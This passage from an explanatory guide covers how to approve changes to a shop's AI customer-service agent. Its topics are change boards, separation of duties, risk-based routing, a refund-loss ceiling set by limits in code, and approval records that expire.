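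These are also correlational surveys, in which people describe their own organisations. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards teams that already use DevOps. Yates notes that companies often create a board after a series of failed releases, so boards may be a response to failing software rather than its cause.

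More recent surveys had similar results. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management is associated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board is not. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* describes a survey of financial firms by Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software. Firms that used a cross-department committee had delivery scores 40–60% lower than firms with long approval chains but no committee. The scores measure delivery performance, so they can't show whether the committees stopped anything harmful. The surveys are good evidence that boards slow delivery, but only weak evidence that they are useless.

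None of the DORA data covers agents, and a delay matters less to an agent's owner. If the shop's board met every Wednesday, release 15 would wait up to a week on top of its 16-day canary. The same wait could more than quadruple the release time for a wording fix that needs only a two-day canary. Either delay could also lead to more failures. DORA's data supported the idea that waiting changes pile up into larger releases, which fail more often. At the shop, a larger release also means more changes that can interact.

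### Why a second person is still needed

The strongest reason for outside approval is separation of duties, which means that no individual controls a process from end to end. These surveys barely measure it. Suppose a developer at the shop can both edit the refund tool and approve the edit. The developer could exempt a friend's account from the limit of one refund per item. The software would then work as the developer intended, so a failure rate would not include the theft.

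DORA accepts this purpose and cites the payment-card industry's security standard and a US government risk framework as examples of rules that require it. But DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends a different method, in which a colleague reviews each change during development, the approval is recorded, and automated tests check for faults. The board would coordinate teams, improve the process and make business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

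Yates adds that a colleague who knows the code will find more problems than a committee working through a week's changes. He says such committees tend to end up asking only whether the change will cause downtime and whether there is a rollback plan.

This is persuasive for the refund tool but less so for the prompt, because reading a prompt does not show what the model will do. Whether the agent should try to settle cases in one reply also depends on customers, about whom an engineer has no special knowledge. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* therefore advises companies to involve both business and technical staff, depending on what a change affects. At the shop, an engineer could approve the code and someone from customer service or accounts could approve the test results. Neither should have written the change,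 and each must be able to stop it, as with effective challenge in banks.

### What organisations do with agents

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed picture of current practice. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which described agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about how they evaluate their agents, 74% said that people check the results, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules. Even if these 31 had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. The respondents were also probably more representative of the researchers' professional networks than of the industry as a whole.

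The interviews show how teams limit what an agent can do. Sixteen of the 20 teams built agents that follow a predefined workflow. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Other teams first test an agent's changes in an isolated copy of the system, or give the agent the same access rights as its user. In the survey, 47% of the agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person stepped in. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get reliability mostly from such constraints rather than from better models.

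*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a later study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, found a similar dependence on people. Seventeen practitioners collected feedback from users, and 12 began with informal "vibe checks". Thirteen had tried automated tests, which practitioners often called "bordering on useless".

These studies describe how people check an agent's work, not how they approve a new version. The closest figures on release approval are for ordinary code. In *Release Assurance*, a survey by LaunchDarkly, which sells release software, 12% of respondents needed manual approval for every change and 10% needed it for none. Most (77%) let some changes through automatically and sent riskier ones to a person.

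### Sorting changes by consequence

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have less time for the changes that need it. AWS warns that if the process is too heavy, teams will go round it when they are in a hurry, and nobody will have a record of what they did. Many IT departments therefore sort changes into three kinds:

- Pre-authorised changes go live once they pass tests that somebody approved earlier.
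- Reviewed changes need a decision each time.
- Emergency changes go live at once, and somebody reviews them afterwards.

AWS suggests sorting an agent's changes by technical scope, such as a prompt edit or a new model, and by business impact. Here is how four changes to the shop's agent might come out:

| Change | Size of the edit | What could get worse | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the prompt | One word | Behaviour inside the existing limits, probably very little | Pre-authorised |
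| Swap the model | One line | Any behaviour inside the existing limits | Pre-authorised if it passes every test in the shop's plan, otherwise reviewed |
| Add a tool that changes delivery addresses | About 200 lines | Parcels could go to a thief | Reviewed |
| Raise the refund cap from $100 to $200 | One digit | A wrong refund could cost twice as much | Reviewed |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to which approval route it needs. A developer who renames variables throughout the order-lookup tool may touch 500 lines without changing anything a customer could notice, while raising the cap changes a single digit. Size is especially misleading for prompts. Changing "you may refund damaged items" to "you should refund damaged items" alters one word, but the agent may stop asking for photographs.

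Someone other than the author should decide whether a wording fix keeps the same meaning, because the author saves weeks by calling the change minor. A colleague can decide in a minute, and if the colleague and the author disagree, the change goes to review.

Comparing permissions is easier than comparing meanings. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an "authority-change review", which compares one version's tools, permissions, memory access and approval rules with the next version's. The shop could run this comparison on every release manifest and automatically send a reviewer any release that gives the agent more power. That would catch a higher cap hidden among 30 harmless edits. The comparison only informs the decision, so other software has to block the release until a person approves it.

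Emergencies need a different rule for agents than for most software. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to handle them, but a 16-day canary can't be finished in an evening. The shop can instead limit emergency changes to those that reduce what the agent can do or restore a version the shop has already tested. Anyone on duty may switch off the refund tool, lower the cap or return to an approved release.

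A new line in the prompt is riskier, because nobody knows what else it will change. It may still be worth adding if the agent is giving dangerous advice and no approved release avoids the problem. The shop could allow such a line for 48 hours, then have the software remove it unless a reviewer has approved it.

### A loss that an approver can calculate

Suppose the shop wants to raise the cap to $200. The refund tool also limits the agent to 50 refunds an hour, and staff can detect a runaway agent and switch the tool off within two hours. The most the shop can lose through refunds in that time is

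$200 per refund × 50 refunds an hour × 2 hours = $20,000.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the total would stay within $20,000 even if the model misread every message, acted on a fraudster's false story or refunded people at random. The real loss would almost certainly be smaller, because the figure counts even correct refunds as losses. With the old cap, the limit is $10,000.

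An approver can be more confident in this figure than in any claim about the agent's behaviour, because the cap and the hourly limit are verified, while the rate of wrong refunds is only sampled. The figure also helps the shop choose an approver. If the head of customer service may spend up to $10,000 without approval, that person can accept the risk of the $100 cap, but someone more senior must accept the risk of the $200 cap.

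The calculation holds only if the enforcement does, and several details could break it:

- If the counter resets on the hour, the agent could pay 50 refunds at 10:59, 50 more after 11:00 and another 50 after 12:00. That is $30,000 in just over an hour. The tool should count the refunds in the last 60 minutes instead.
- If the shop runs four copies of the agent and each has its own counter, the limit is really 200 refunds an hour.
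- If two requests arrive together when the count is 49, both may pass. The tool must check and update the count in one step.
- If the agent can also issue gift vouchers, it has a way to give away money that the calculation leaves out.

Developers can test the first three by sending the tool a burst of refund requests from several copies at once.

The two hours are the weakest part of the calculation, because they depend on staff noticing the problem. Staff would probably notice 50 refunds an hour at $200 each. They might take much longer to notice a modest rise in refunds for the wrong item, and over two days the same formula gives $480,000. A daily limit in the code would reduce the possible loss. If a third of the shop's 2,000 daily cases end in a refund, and the average refund is $40, the agent normally pays out about $27,000 a day. A limit of $35,000 in any 24 hours would cap the two-day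 loss at $70,000, even if nobody noticed the problem. However, the tool might stop on a busy day after Christmas, and a person would have to decide whether to raise the limit.

A ceiling on losses doesn't show that the higher cap is a good idea. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer systems, lists six questions to answer before giving an agent more authority: what evidence supports its claims, which tools it can call, which calls change anything, how it expresses doubt or declines to act, what confirms a recovery or triggers a rollback, and what level of testing supports the new authority.

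The last question is the hardest for the shop. All the agent's past refunds were for $100 or less, so they are weak evidence about more expensive items. A customer who invents damage has more to gain from a $180 chair than from a $40 lamp, and the higher cap may attract such customers. The shop could require staff approval for each refund above $100 for the first month and count how many staff reject.

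### What the limit leaves out

Refund limits can only limit harm done through the refund tool. An agent that wrongly refused every refund would stay far below the $20,000 limit while denying hundreds of customers money they were owed. An agent could also promise a discount that the shop has to honour, email one customer's address to another, or explain how to rewire a broken lamp.

Code can limit some of these harms. If the lookup tool returns only the orders of the customer who is writing, the agent can't leak anyone else's orders through that tool, though long-term memory could still hold another customer's details. A limit of 100 emails an hour would allow at most 200 emails in two hours. But it wouldn't limit the harm from a single bad email, so to prevent that harm the approver still depends on tests, or on taking the task away from the agent.

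Tight limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that can refund only $5 is very safe but almost useless, because staff would have to handle nearly every refund. Pan and colleagues found that teams knowingly give up some of an agent's abilities to gain more control. The approver should see both the control each limit adds and the abilities it removes, including how many cases it sends to staff.

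### What the approval record should contain

*Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that when people approve a step outside the system that carries it out, the log may keep their decision but not the evidence they reviewed. "Approved, 20 January" is of little use to someone who has to find out in March why the agent gave dangerous advice. Fleming similarly notes that firms can fail audits because nobody can find the evidence in old emails and meeting notes. The shop should store the evidence with the decision.

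For release 15, the record might fit on one page:

| Entry | Release 15 |
|---|---|
| What is changing | Model, temperature and one line of the prompt, with a link to the full manifest |
| Limits in code | $100 a refund, one refund per item, 50 refunds an hour |
| Evidence | 200 shadow cases and 1,600 canary cases, with their trajectories |
| Known failures | 16 wrong refunds in the canary, five of them involving gift cards; advice on rewiring a lamp in a trial |
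| Untested areas | January's returned presents; too few cases in Spanish to judge |
| Remaining risk | Up to $10,000 in refunds before staff stop the agent; no limit in code on harm from bad advice |
| Objections | The accounts reviewer wants staff to answer all questions about repairs |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name, who can switch the agent off |
| Approver | The finance director, by name, who did not work on the release |
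| Expiry | 20 July 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

A team eager to launch will be tempted to write little in the rows on failures, untested areas and objections. An empty row should make the approver suspicious, since no test covers everything. Each objection should appear in the objector's own words, with a written answer, because vague unease is easy to overrule when the numbers look good, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

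The approver decides once, on the evidence available that day, while the owner watches the agent afterwards and has to act if the evidence changes. Without a named owner, a weekend alarm may go to a shared mailbox that nobody reads.

The deployment software should also check the record. *Guarded Commits* describes a design in which the workflow stops at the approval step and cannot complete the action without a recorded decision. The shop could do the same by storing the manifest's hash in the approval and refusing to deploy a manifest with any other hash. If someone edits the prompt after the finance director has signed, the hashes no longer match and the release stops.

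An approval should expire because the agent's surroundings can change even when the agent does not. The shop may start selling electrical goods, change its refund policy or attract more fraud. AWS recommends periodic reviews, for example every quarter, to check that an agent still fits the business. But people can postpone a review while the agent keeps running. An expiry date makes postponement less risky if the software enforces it. When the approval expires on 20 July, the agent could keep answering questions while staff approve each refund, until somebody renews the approval.

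Some events should end the approval sooner. These might include a confirmed change in the provider's model, a wrong-refund rate above 2%, or a single email that discloses another customer's address. Renewal should require new evidence, such as a sample of reviewed cases from the previous month, because otherwise the approver will probably sign the same page again.
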